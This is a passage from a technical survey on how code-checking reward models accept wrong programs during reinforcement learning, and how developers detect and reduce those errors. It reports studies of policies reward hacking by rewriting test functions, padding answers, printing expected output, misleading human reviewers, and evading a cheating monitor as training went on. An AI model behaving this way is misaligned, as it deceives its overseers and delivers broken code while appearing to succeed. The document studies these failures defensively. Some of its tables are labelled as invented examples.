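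Offline metrics are measured on a fixed set of programs before training. Zhu and colleagues report several of these metrics for five reward models, along with the average score of the 8B policy trained with each model.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, code | Best-of-8 selection | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 73.6 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 66.9 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 73.1 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
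| CodeScaler, 4B | 76.3 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 76.9 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

Among the three CodeScaler models, those with higher scores on either offline metric trained better policies. This pattern did not hold across different kinds of reward model. AceCodeRM scored 6.7 points below SkyworkRM on RM-Bench's code tasks and slightly below it at selection, but trained a policy 3.9 points better. The smallest CodeScaler was the worst of the five at selection but trained a better policy than either of those older models did.

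The syntax checks explain some of this, but SkyworkRM remained behind AceCodeRM even with them. Another likely reason is that the metrics came from a different model's programs, and a reward model can be better at judging one model's code than another's. Zhu and colleagues measured selection on programs by ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, while the policy in training was Qwen3-8B-Base, the model whose programs CodeScaler had learned from.

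AUC has a better record so far. In the experiments by Shum and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, the reward model with the higher AUC trained the better policy. But these are only a few comparisons, and they don't show how low AUC has to be before training fails. Verifier B's run collapsed, while the DeepSWE Verifier's run stayed flat.

### How much of the damage came from accepted wrong code

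Neither Shum and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report an FPR at a fixed threshold, but their other figures allow rough estimates if we assume that the scores of correct and wrong programs follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations. CodeScaler's average scores for correct and wrong programs on training problems were 1.71 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them would give an FPR and an FNR of about 20% each. A threshold that rejects only 10% of correct programs would accept about 33% of wrong ones. For SWE-RM, an AUC of 0.783 implies that both error rates are about 29% at the threshold where they are equal.

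If errors of this size were random, they would slow training without reversing it. Even a reward model as weak as verifier B should help a little, provided its AUC was above 0.5. The collapse of training with verifier B therefore suggests either that the policy could repeat the errors or that the training itself was unstable. Shum and colleagues did not examine the patches that verifier B rewarded, so their results can't distinguish these causes.

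Zhu and colleagues examined CodeScaler's mistakes and found that it tends to overrate long answers and underrate short ones, a bias that a policy could exploit. When a wrong program scored highest in its group, its code was on average 28% longer than that of correct programs that scored highest, and it contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. Correct programs that scored lowest came from responses half as long as those of wrong programs. The bias did not stop the policy from improving in the 650-step run, perhaps because correctness still affected the score more than length did.

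## Detecting the errors before and during training

If a reward model overrates long programs, its scores rise whether the policy is writing better code or just longer code, so detecting the errors requires evidence from outside the reward model. The best evidence comes from running programs, which a developer can start doing before training.

### A leakage audit of the starting policy

Zhang audited MBPP's original tests before training on them. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained policy and ran them on both the original tests and EvalPlus's extra ones. A task's leakage is then

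$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{accepted programs that fail the stronger tests}}{\text{accepted programs}}$$

For the 250 training tasks, this took 4,000 programs and no training.

A developer can audit a reward model the same way, with a score threshold in place of the original tests. Suppose the reward model accepts 10 of the 16 programs for a task, and three of those fail the stronger tests, so the leakage is 30%. If five of the six rejected programs also fail, the task's FPR is 3/8 and its FNR is 1/8. Leakage covers only accepted programs, but running the rejected ones takes little compute and reveals the false negatives.

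Sixteen programs are too few to estimate one task's rate precisely, but they are enough to rank tasks. Zhang compared the leakage ranking with a ranking of tasks by the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80 over 216 tasks (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85). Controlling for task difficulty barely changed the correlation, and in two other model families it was 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

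The audit shows where false positives will occur during training, but not how much harm they will do. Training on MBPP's leaky tests did no measurable harm on held-out tasks, and only about half of the programs flagged as false positives were actually wrong. Reading some of them is therefore worthwhile before concluding that the checker is at fault. Reviewers can be selective, because 18 tasks accounted for about half of the false positives during training.

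A measured leakage of zero can be misleading when few programs pass the original tests. In each model family, one task had zero leakage in the audit, yet more than half of its rewarded programs failed the extra tests during training. The untrained policies had passed the original tests on these tasks only one to four times in 16 attempts. Even with four accepted programs and no errors, the true leakage could still be 60%, so hard tasks need more than 16 samples. Programs written during training also revealed leaks on 74 tasks that had previously shown none, but these leaks added almost nothing to the total.

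A bigger limitation of the audit for a reward model is that it can find the model's errors only on programs that the starting policy already writes. That was enough on MBPP, but during training a policy may begin to write other programs that the reward model scores wrongly.

Each sampled program has both a score and a true label, so a developer can also check whether the accepted wrong programs are longer or more heavily commented than the rejected ones. From the same sample, the developer can measure any such feature's starting frequency and conditional advantage, the two quantities that Egashira and colleagues linked to plateaus and collapses.

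### Programs that must fail

A starting policy may never submit an empty answer or a solution to the wrong task, so a developer has to write these probes by hand. A useful set includes:

- an empty answer, and one that contains only comments
- code that doesn't parse
- a correct solution to a different task
- a function that always returns the same value
- a program that prints the example's expected output without computing it

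None of these should score as high as a correct solution to the same task. That comparison needs no threshold.

A reward model may accept code that doesn't parse, so Zhu and colleagues added syntax checks. LLM judges can fail worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which single symbols and stock opening phrases, submitted as answers, had an average false positive rate of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B and 14.6% with GPT-4o. They also cite ten training runs on mathematics against an LLM judge, five of which collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty answers. Scoring an empty answer before training takes seconds and might have exposed the weakness.

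*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested such probes on checkers with deliberate faults. The code tasks were small, such as reversing a string, and the wrong programs included syntax errors, wrong function names, infinite loops and hard-coded outputs. One faulty checker ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, while a stricter checker accepted none. Ray then fixed the faults one at a time. Ignoring printed text lowered the FPR from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero. The experiments ran in plain Python without a GPU.

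These rates depend on which faults and probes Ray chose, so they don't show how often a real checker accepts a policy's mistakes. The code probes included no correct programs, so the FNR is unknown. A checker can pass every must-fail probe by rejecting everything. In a related test, a validator for structured data rejected all 80 wrong inputs, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A probe set therefore also needs correct programs, including some in unusual styles.

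A fixed list of triggers will miss those that nobody thought of, but a search can find some of them. Ray altered the wrong answers that the faulty checkers had accepted and tried again, and the checkers accepted every answer in the next batch. With a learned reward model, a developer could start from a wrong program, make changes that don't affect its behavior, such as adding comments or renaming variables, and check whether the score rises. The policy could also learn any change that reliably raises the score.

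### Reward and true success at each checkpoint

Once training starts, the main check is to plot true success beside the reward. At each checkpoint, the policy writes programs for tasks kept out of training, and the developer runs those programs against strong tests. Gupta and Joshi include such a comparison in their recommended reporting protocol.

In the *Countdown-Code* (2026) testbed, software can compute the true reward exactly because the tasks are arithmetic puzzles in a coding format. The training reward comes from a test file that the policy can rewrite. An attempt counts as reward hacking if it earns the training reward but not the true one. Ordinary programming tasks have no exact true reward, so test results on a sample of well-tested tasks have to substitute for it.

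The table gives invented results for a training run that goes wrong. The reward is the share of programs that the reward model accepts.

| Step | Reward | Truly correct | FPR | FNR | Accepted and wrong, share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 53% | 45% | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | 72% | 46% | 55% | 8% | 30% |
| 300 | 89% | 40% | 85% | 5% | 51% |

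The reward rises throughout, so a developer who saw only the reward would keep the last checkpoint. True success hardly improves after step 100 and then falls. The error rates show that this is because the reward model accepts far more wrong programs than it did at the start; its FNR has, if anything, improved. The last column is useful because a high FPR matters little once the policy writes few wrong programs.

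If training uses raw scores, the developer can plot the average scores of correct and incorrect programs separately. A shrinking gap between the two averages on the same tasks is the equivalent warning sign.

Error rates from a single checkpoint are noisy. With 200 wrong programs from different tasks at each of two checkpoints, a rise in the FPR from 30% to 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points, so it is barely detectable. Measuring the error rates on the same tasks at every checkpoint helps, because otherwise a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the reward model's accuracy.

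The tests for this check should come from a different source than any used in training. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems with test files that the agents could read and edit, and withheld up to ten of each problem's tests. In three cases, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem but passed both the visible and the withheld tests. The original test suite covered these problems poorly, so the visible and withheld tests had the same gaps. The withheld tests also raised some false alarms when an honest attempt missed one edge case or ran too slowly.

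Developers often choose a reward model because their tasks have no tests, so this check is hardest on the tasks that most need it. They can still monitor the reward model's errors on tasks that do have tests, but it may make different errors on the rest. For those tasks, someone has to read a sample of programs or write tests for them.

### How many programs to check by hand

Spot checks can find out whether the reward model is accepting wrong programs at all. If a share $w$ of the rewarded programs is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one is

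$$1 - (1-w)^n$$

With $w = 0.05$ and $n = 59$, this is 95.2%. The number needed grows quickly when errors are rare:

| Share of rewarded programs that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If 59 checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rewarded programs are wrong. If the checks find three errors, the estimated error rate is 5.1%, but its 95% interval runs from 1.7% to 13.9%, so a sample this size is good for detecting a problem but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is.

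The calculation assumes that the developer draws each program at random from everything rewarded at that checkpoint, and that whoever checks a wrong program will recognise that it is wrong. Reading all eight programs from each of seven tasks takes about as long as reading the random sample but reveals much less, because programs for the same task tend to share mistakes.

### The highest-scoring programs

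Reviewers should check a random sample of programs and also the highest-scoring ones, because training on raw scores reinforces those most strongly. The highest-scoring programs are a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate, but they are the most likely to contain a trick the policy has learned.

*Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Lua. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and, in this experiment, 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. Plotting the two parts of the reward separately showed that the average from partial rewards was rising faster than the average from full ones. Reading the programs explained the difference. The model often announced a "draft" and then ignored the problem, for instance by just printing "0".

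To test a learned reward, which has no separate parts to plot, a developer can rewrite high-scoring programs without changing what they do and score them again. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy, trained on a reward model for reasoning steps, that lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased. For code, an automatic formatter can strip the comments and rename the variables. A large drop in the score means the reward depends partly on style.

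Length and variety are easy to track. In two of the runs described earlier, the policy's attempts suddenly became very short or extremely long as training failed. A policy may also write longer answers for good reasons, so such a change is a reason to read some of the programs. Variety is a less reliable warning sign. A drop in variety would reveal a policy that prints "0" on every task, but not one that keeps writing different wrong programs, as in Zhang's study. Gupta and Joshi likewise advise against using entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's output is, as a sign that training is healthy.

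### Why a second judge may repeat the mistakes

A developer who can't run the programs can instead have a second model review the ones the reward model accepts. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the reward model accepts 30% of wrong programs and the second model accepts 10%. If their errors were independent, the second model would also accept 10% of the reward model's false positives. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would accept 28%.

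That correlation comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The true label was the majority view of 100 people. The formula that converts correlated programs into independent ones works for judges too:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

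Because the judges' errors were correlated, nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

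Kohli found a similar result, 1.99 effective votes, when the judges chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Neither task was code review, and Kohli warns that the correlation may be different for code review.

Choosing a different kind of model as the reviewer may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. CodeScaler is built on a Qwen model, so another Qwen model would be a poor choice to review its verdicts. But the same study found higher correlation between more accurate models, and Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different families. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges grading against written criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of automated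 judge.

Zhang tested judges on code directly, in an exploratory follow-up to the MBPP study. The judges read programs without running them and tried to separate truly wrong false positives from correct programs. On programs by the small trained policies, GPT-5.6 had an AUC of 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, then did the same task on programs that the two of them had written. Their AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.64, whether a model was judging its own programs or the other's. A judge that works well at the start of training may therefore become much less useful as the policy improves. The two sets of programs also differed in other ways, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

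Judges do better at recognising open cheating, such as hard-coded test answers, which are easier to spot than unintentional mistakes in plausible code. Gabor and colleagues compared seven judges with human reviewers on 308 submissions from two coding agents. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. However, the data included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. The reviewers also mainly checked submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so they could have overlooked cheating that every method missed.

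### What human reviewers miss

Human reviewers also produce false positives, and training may make these more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on APPS by training a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a reward meant to imitate a hurried reviewer. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another (0.63).

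Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model wrote before and after training for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. The true labels came from the full APPS tests, which average 34 per problem.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' overall error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
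| Reviewers' FPR | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The FPR covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems the model solved can't explain the rise. The share of programs that the reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, although the model had barely improved. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors after training, but with so few reviewers the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.049).

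Training made the model's wrong programs harder to catch. Before training, they typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterward some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the full tests instead, its wrong programs misled reviewers far less often.

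Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the setup may explain much of the effect. In the programming experiment, the training software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The limit may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read code, whether or not such code helped to fool anyone. They did not rerun this experiment, and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its result.

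The main evidence from Chandna and colleagues concerns a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The model saw so little of each story that it usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. But the hacking also disappeared when they kept the new model and prompts and shortened the stories again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers.

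In a reply published with the critique, researchers from the original study defended its design. They said cut-off inputs are common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to read it. They had deliberately used a flawed reward, but had never instructed the model to mislead people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

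The programming result is therefore weaker than it looks from its headline numbers, but nobody has overturned it. We would also expect it if a policy trains on a reward that resembles a hurried reviewer's judgments. A reward model trained on test results resembles those judgments less, so the effect may be smaller there.

Developers can measure how often their reviewers make mistakes by mixing in programs whose correct labels they already know, sampled from the current policy and shown without scores. If 5% of rewarded programs are wrong, reviewers who catch every error need 59 spot checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers who accept 47.9% of wrong programs, as those in Wen and colleagues' study did after the policy was trained, need 114.

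## Reducing the errors or their effect

A developer who has audited a reward model can use the labelled programs from the audit to choose a better threshold or to correct the rewards for known error rates. Other remedies require more, such as several samples per task, a retrained reward model or a second model to detect cheating.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, 200 of them correct, and a reward model scores each one between 0 and 1. These invented counts illustrate the effect of four thresholds.

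| Threshold | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | FPR | FNR | J | Precision | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 400 | 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 32% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 200 | 25% | 15% | 0.60 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 130 | 64 | 8% | 35% | 0.57 | 67% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 8 | 1% | 70% | 0.29 | 88% | 46% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 136 false positives and adds 40 false negatives. J is highest at 0.5, while precision keeps rising up to a threshold of 0.9. Gupta and Joshi list the choice between J and precision as an open disagreement. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to favour precision, while Rad and colleagues advise them to maximise J rather than precision alone.

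In this example, neither rule gives the threshold that leaves GRPO the most signal. The last column shows the share of a perfect checker's signal that remains despite random errors in a large group, and it is highest at a threshold of 0.7. On tasks that the policy solves 80% of the time, the same four thresholds would leave 52%, 54%, 46% and 27%, so maximising J would give the best one. The share equals the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the true labels, so a developer can compute it from a labelled sample, provided the sample has the policy's usual mix of correct and wrong programs.

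Very strict thresholds do worse in small groups. At a threshold of 0.9, the checker rejects all eight programs in 57% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Accounting for these groups lowers the share of the signal that remains from 46% to about 33%.

These calculations leave out exploitable false positives, which are a reason to favour precision. But a stricter threshold helps only if those false positives score lower than correct programs. In the ball-sorting example, the wrong program outscored the correct one, so any threshold that rejects the wrong program also rejects the correct one. A threshold also has no effect when training uses raw scores.

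A checker with low precision can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which models were trained on their own majority answers. A checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved results on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when its verdicts were used to weight the votes, but it did harm when it was used to remove answers.

### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a correction from supervised learning with noisy labels. If $\tilde r$ is the checker's verdict, 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

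$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With RM-Mistral-7B's error rates on APPS, J is 0.237, so an accepted program gets a reward of 1.98 and a rejected one gets −2.24. The reward model accepts 53% of wrong programs and rejects 47%, so the average reward for a wrong program is 0. The average for a correct program is 1, and both averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give.

In ordinary GRPO, this correction does not change the advantages. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/J. For example, in a group with four acceptances and four rejections, the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the correction.

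El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the divisor. They estimate the variance that the true labels would have had by subtracting the part that comes from the checker's errors:

$$Z = \text{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\bar r)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average corrected reward, which estimates the policy's success rate. GRPO then divides by $\sqrt{Z}$.

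If 30% of the policy's programs are correct, RM-Mistral-7B's error rates give the corrected rewards a variance of 4.27 in a large group. The checker's errors account for 4.06 of this, and the variance of the true labels (0.3 × 0.7) accounts for the other 0.21. Dividing by √0.21 instead of √4.27 makes every advantage 4.5 times as large, which restores the average signal to its full size. However, it enlarges the random errors by the same factor, so they obscure the signal as much as before.

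The estimate is also unreliable in small groups. El Mansouri and colleagues sampled five answers per question. If RM-Mistral-7B accepted only one of five programs, Z would be −2.6, but a variance cannot be negative. Their algorithm replaces such values with a small positive minimum, and dividing by its square root could produce very large advantages.

### What the correction achieved on APPS

For their APPS experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so needs no variance fix. The correction then multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or about 4.2. On the 3,765 test problems, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 9.01% to 10.50% (about 56 more problems solved), and Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 8.55% to 8.68% (about 5 more). All the runs used a single random seed.

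A constant factor doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, and AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, largely cancels any constant factor applied to the whole gradient. So the correction probably worked mainly by giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. Lowering the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to about 0.0024 might have had much the same effect, but the paper includes no such run.

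The gains in mathematics are larger but also hard to interpret. With AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the correction on exact labels with artificial errors added, at an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%. It raised the same model's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% reached by training on the exact labels. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but larger effective updates could also explain the result.

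El Mansouri and colleagues' GRPO runs give an idea of how much results vary by chance. With RLHFlow's reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction, 79.1% with the corrected reward and the variance fix, and 72.8% with the corrected reward alone. By their own argument, correcting the reward alone should leave every advantage unchanged, so the 3.7-point drop from the uncorrected run more likely reflects variation between runs. They instead take the drop as evidence that both parts of the method are necessary. The drop is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full method.

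The error rates are also doubtful because they come from inserted bugs. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all tasks, so if J is positive overall but negative on some tasks, the correction strengthens the push toward wrong programs on those tasks.

Nobody has tested the method against an exploitable false positive, and it has no obvious way to stop one. An accepted wrong program still gets a higher reward than a rejected one, and the correction widens the gap. Gupta and Joshi also cite a related correction that failed on wrong labels resembling the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

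### Discarding scores in the unreliable range

A reward model may be more reliable when its scores are high or low than when they are moderate. Zhang and Shen (2024), in *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation*, observed this on HumanEval and used it to decide which programs to train on. Their policy, a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote five programs per task. The reward model ranked the programs, and training used about two of the five. They trained the policy with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward.

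| Programs used for training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| All five | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Highest-scoring and a random other | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest-scoring only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |

Keeping only the best program removed most of the benefit of training. Zhang and Shen attribute this to the lack of bad examples for comparison.

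The gains from the two better filters are small. The LeetCode set has 160 problems, so the model trained with the best filter solved about five more than the model trained on all five programs. Zhang and Shen also reported each method's best checkpoint on each benchmark, which favours methods with a checkpoint that scored high by chance.

They did find a way to compare filters before training that takes little compute. For each filter, they grouped the kept programs by score and measured how well the average score predicted the average correctness. R² was 0.89 when the filter kept all five programs, 0.95 when it kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and 0.45 when it kept only the highest-scoring one. The last filter gave the worst result after training, as its low R² predicted.

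The method may transfer poorly to GRPO. If a group contains only the highest-scoring program and the lowest-scoring one, their advantages are always +1 and −1, even if the scores are close or both programs are wrong. Filtering out the programs with middling scores also keeps the most dangerous false positives, because a trick that the policy has learned would produce some of the highest scores.

Later methods discard samples for other reasons. Gupta and Joshi describe DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that drops groups in which every response earned the same reward but doesn't identify wrong scores.

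### Retraining the reward model on its failures

A developer who can retrain the reward model can try to remove the errors themselves. The difficulty is finding enough of them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search, in a method called REFORM:

1. To find false negatives, a model trained to give good responses proposes likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that most lowers the reward model's score. A second term keeps the text fluent.
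2. To find false positives, a model trained to give bad responses proposes the tokens, and the search picks those that raise the score.
3. The developer keeps only the responses that reverse the correct ranking, adds them to the training data with the right labels, and retrains the reward model from scratch.

Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of 5% of the original training pairs, and adding these increased the data by about 10%. The retrained reward models were, on average, less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, which are drops of 3 and 9 pairs out of 512.

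Both datasets concerned the safety of chat responses, so the effect on code is unknown. Code should suit the method better in one respect, because a developer can run an altered program against tests, whereas Pathmanathan and Huang needed other language models to check whether an altered response was still good or bad.

Gupta and Joshi cite a reinforcement learning experiment that tested fine-tuning an LLM judge for mathematics on short strings that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The fine-tuning also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of fine-tuning isn't enough.

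### How much a code checker learns from its own mistakes

The retraining method also matters. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained checkers to pick the one correct program from two to five candidates for a contest problem. Its full method used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice. The paper compared this with training only on the checker's correct choices and with training on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. The table gives the share of correct choices, which would be about 32% with random guessing.

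| Training method | 1.5B checker, average | 14B checker, average | 14B, altered programs | 14B, nearly correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the checker's own right and wrong choices | 44.4% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 66.8% |
| Right choices only | 32.3% | 67.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Answers collected beforehand | 21.1% | 73.9% | 71.1% | 67.6% |

To make the altered programs, Venkatkrishna and colleagues changed wrong programs in ways known to bias LLM judges in their favor, and correct programs in ways known to bias judges against them. The 14B checkers scored 88.0%, 75.6% and 82.6% on unaltered programs from the same set, so the alterations lowered the GRPO checker's score by only 4.4 points, compared with 13.5 and 11.5 for the other two. Learning from its current mistakes seems to have made the GRPO checker harder to fool with superficial changes.

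The last column is less encouraging because the three methods gave almost the same result on wrong candidates that passed 70% to 90% of their tests. A policy that already writes good code may produce many such programs.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured only how often the checker picked the right program, so its false positive and false negative rates are unknown. They also did not train a policy with any of the checkers, which leaves open whether a checker that chooses better among candidate programs also provides a better reward.

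### When retraining makes a judge stop reporting bugs

Reinforcement learning can also make a judge worse. *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026) studies a judge that either calls a program correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which the program fails. Running the program on that input can confirm the bug, but no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct. The judge therefore receives a reward of $b$ for any verdict of "correct", without a check, and $r$ for an input that does make the program fail.

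If a share $p$ of the judge's counterexamples work, reporting a bug earns $pr$ on average, while calling the buggy program correct always earns $b$. Training should therefore favour reporting bugs only if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, $p$ was 0.735 before training, so the reward for a working counterexample has to be more than 1.36 times the reward for the verdict "correct". The experiment tested this model and Phi-3.5, usually with one run at each reward ratio. At a ratio of 0.95, both models almost stopped reporting bugs, so their FPR was close to 100%. At a ratio of 2, both continued to report them.

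Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite error, rejecting correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the two models caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs (FPRs of 7% and 13%) but accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct ones (FNRs of 55% and 48%), down from 80% and 74% before training. Rewarding the verdict "buggy" on buggy programs had made the models more likely to give it on correct ones too. When the Qwen model trained on buggy programs alone, it accepted no correct programs by step 30.

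These rewards were deliberately extreme. They rewarded the verdict "correct" on every buggy program, as if the tests had missed every bug. With good tests, a developer can withhold that reward on most buggy programs, so the problem remains only where the tests miss the bug. The paper also recommends starting with a large reward and reducing it once the judge's counterexamples have improved. This schedule kept judges honest in Datalog, a logic-programming language, but it has not been tried on ordinary code.

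### Adding a monitor

A monitor looks for signs of cheating, while the main checker judges correctness. In a benchmark of such monitors, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the program redefine the function running its tests. Before this training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO without a monitor, it exploited the loophole in 79%.

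The researchers compared two ways of handling programs that a monitor flagged. Penalty cancelled the program's reward for correctness, while screening left the program out of the update. They ran each setup three times.

With a monitor that was always right, the model exploited the loophole in about 0% of answers under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. With either method, it solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Screening worked less well because it didn't discourage related habits, such as replacing the test function. A correct solution that did this could still earn a full reward, and the habit made the exploit easier for the model to find.

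The difference between screening and the penalty was clearer with inaccurate monitors. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time during training but flagged 85% to 95% of the exploits. Screening with this judge failed in two of three runs, while the penalty still offered protection. Across all the monitors, the exploit rate exceeded 20% in four screening runs but in only one penalty run.

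False alarms reduced coding ability under both methods. A penalty takes the reward away from a correct program that the monitor flags by mistake, and screening removes that program from a batch that may contain few correct ones. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with a penalty. A developer with an inaccurate monitor therefore has to trade protection against coding ability.

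The size of the penalty matters as well. A program in the benchmark earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing its tests, and the penalty was also 3. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, an exploit earns on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong program earns only 0.5, so the policy still gains by cheating when it can't solve the problem. This happened in one run. The penalty must exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33, to remove the incentive. A larger penalty would also further reduce the reward for correct programs that the monitor flags by mistake.

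The policy can learn to evade the monitor too. In runs where the exploit spread, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training. In one of these runs, answers grew much longer, and the monitor was less accurate on long answers.

Gupta and Joshi describe an alternative that uses the policy's activations. It reduces the advantage of answers that score high on an activation direction associated with taking shortcuts. For Phi-4-mini, this lowered the exploitation rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the success rate on LeetCode problems from 1.2% to 12.0%.

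In all these experiments, the policy could overwrite the tests. A learned reward model may give a wrong program a high score even when the code contains no visible trick. A monitor would then have to recognise that the code is wrong, which the reward model has already failed to do. Monitors are more promising when the exploit has a recognisable form, such as an empty answer or pages of comments.

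### Which remedies have been tested on which errors

Only seven of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The table adds three remedies from earlier sections: combining scores with test results, checking syntax before scoring, and using correct rewards on some steps. The middle column covers errors that reward models and judges make without any planted fault. These errors are usually a mixture of kinds. "Untested" marks pairings with no known training experiment.

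| Remedy | Random errors | Natural errors | Exploitable false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a better threshold | Calculations only | Untested | Untested |
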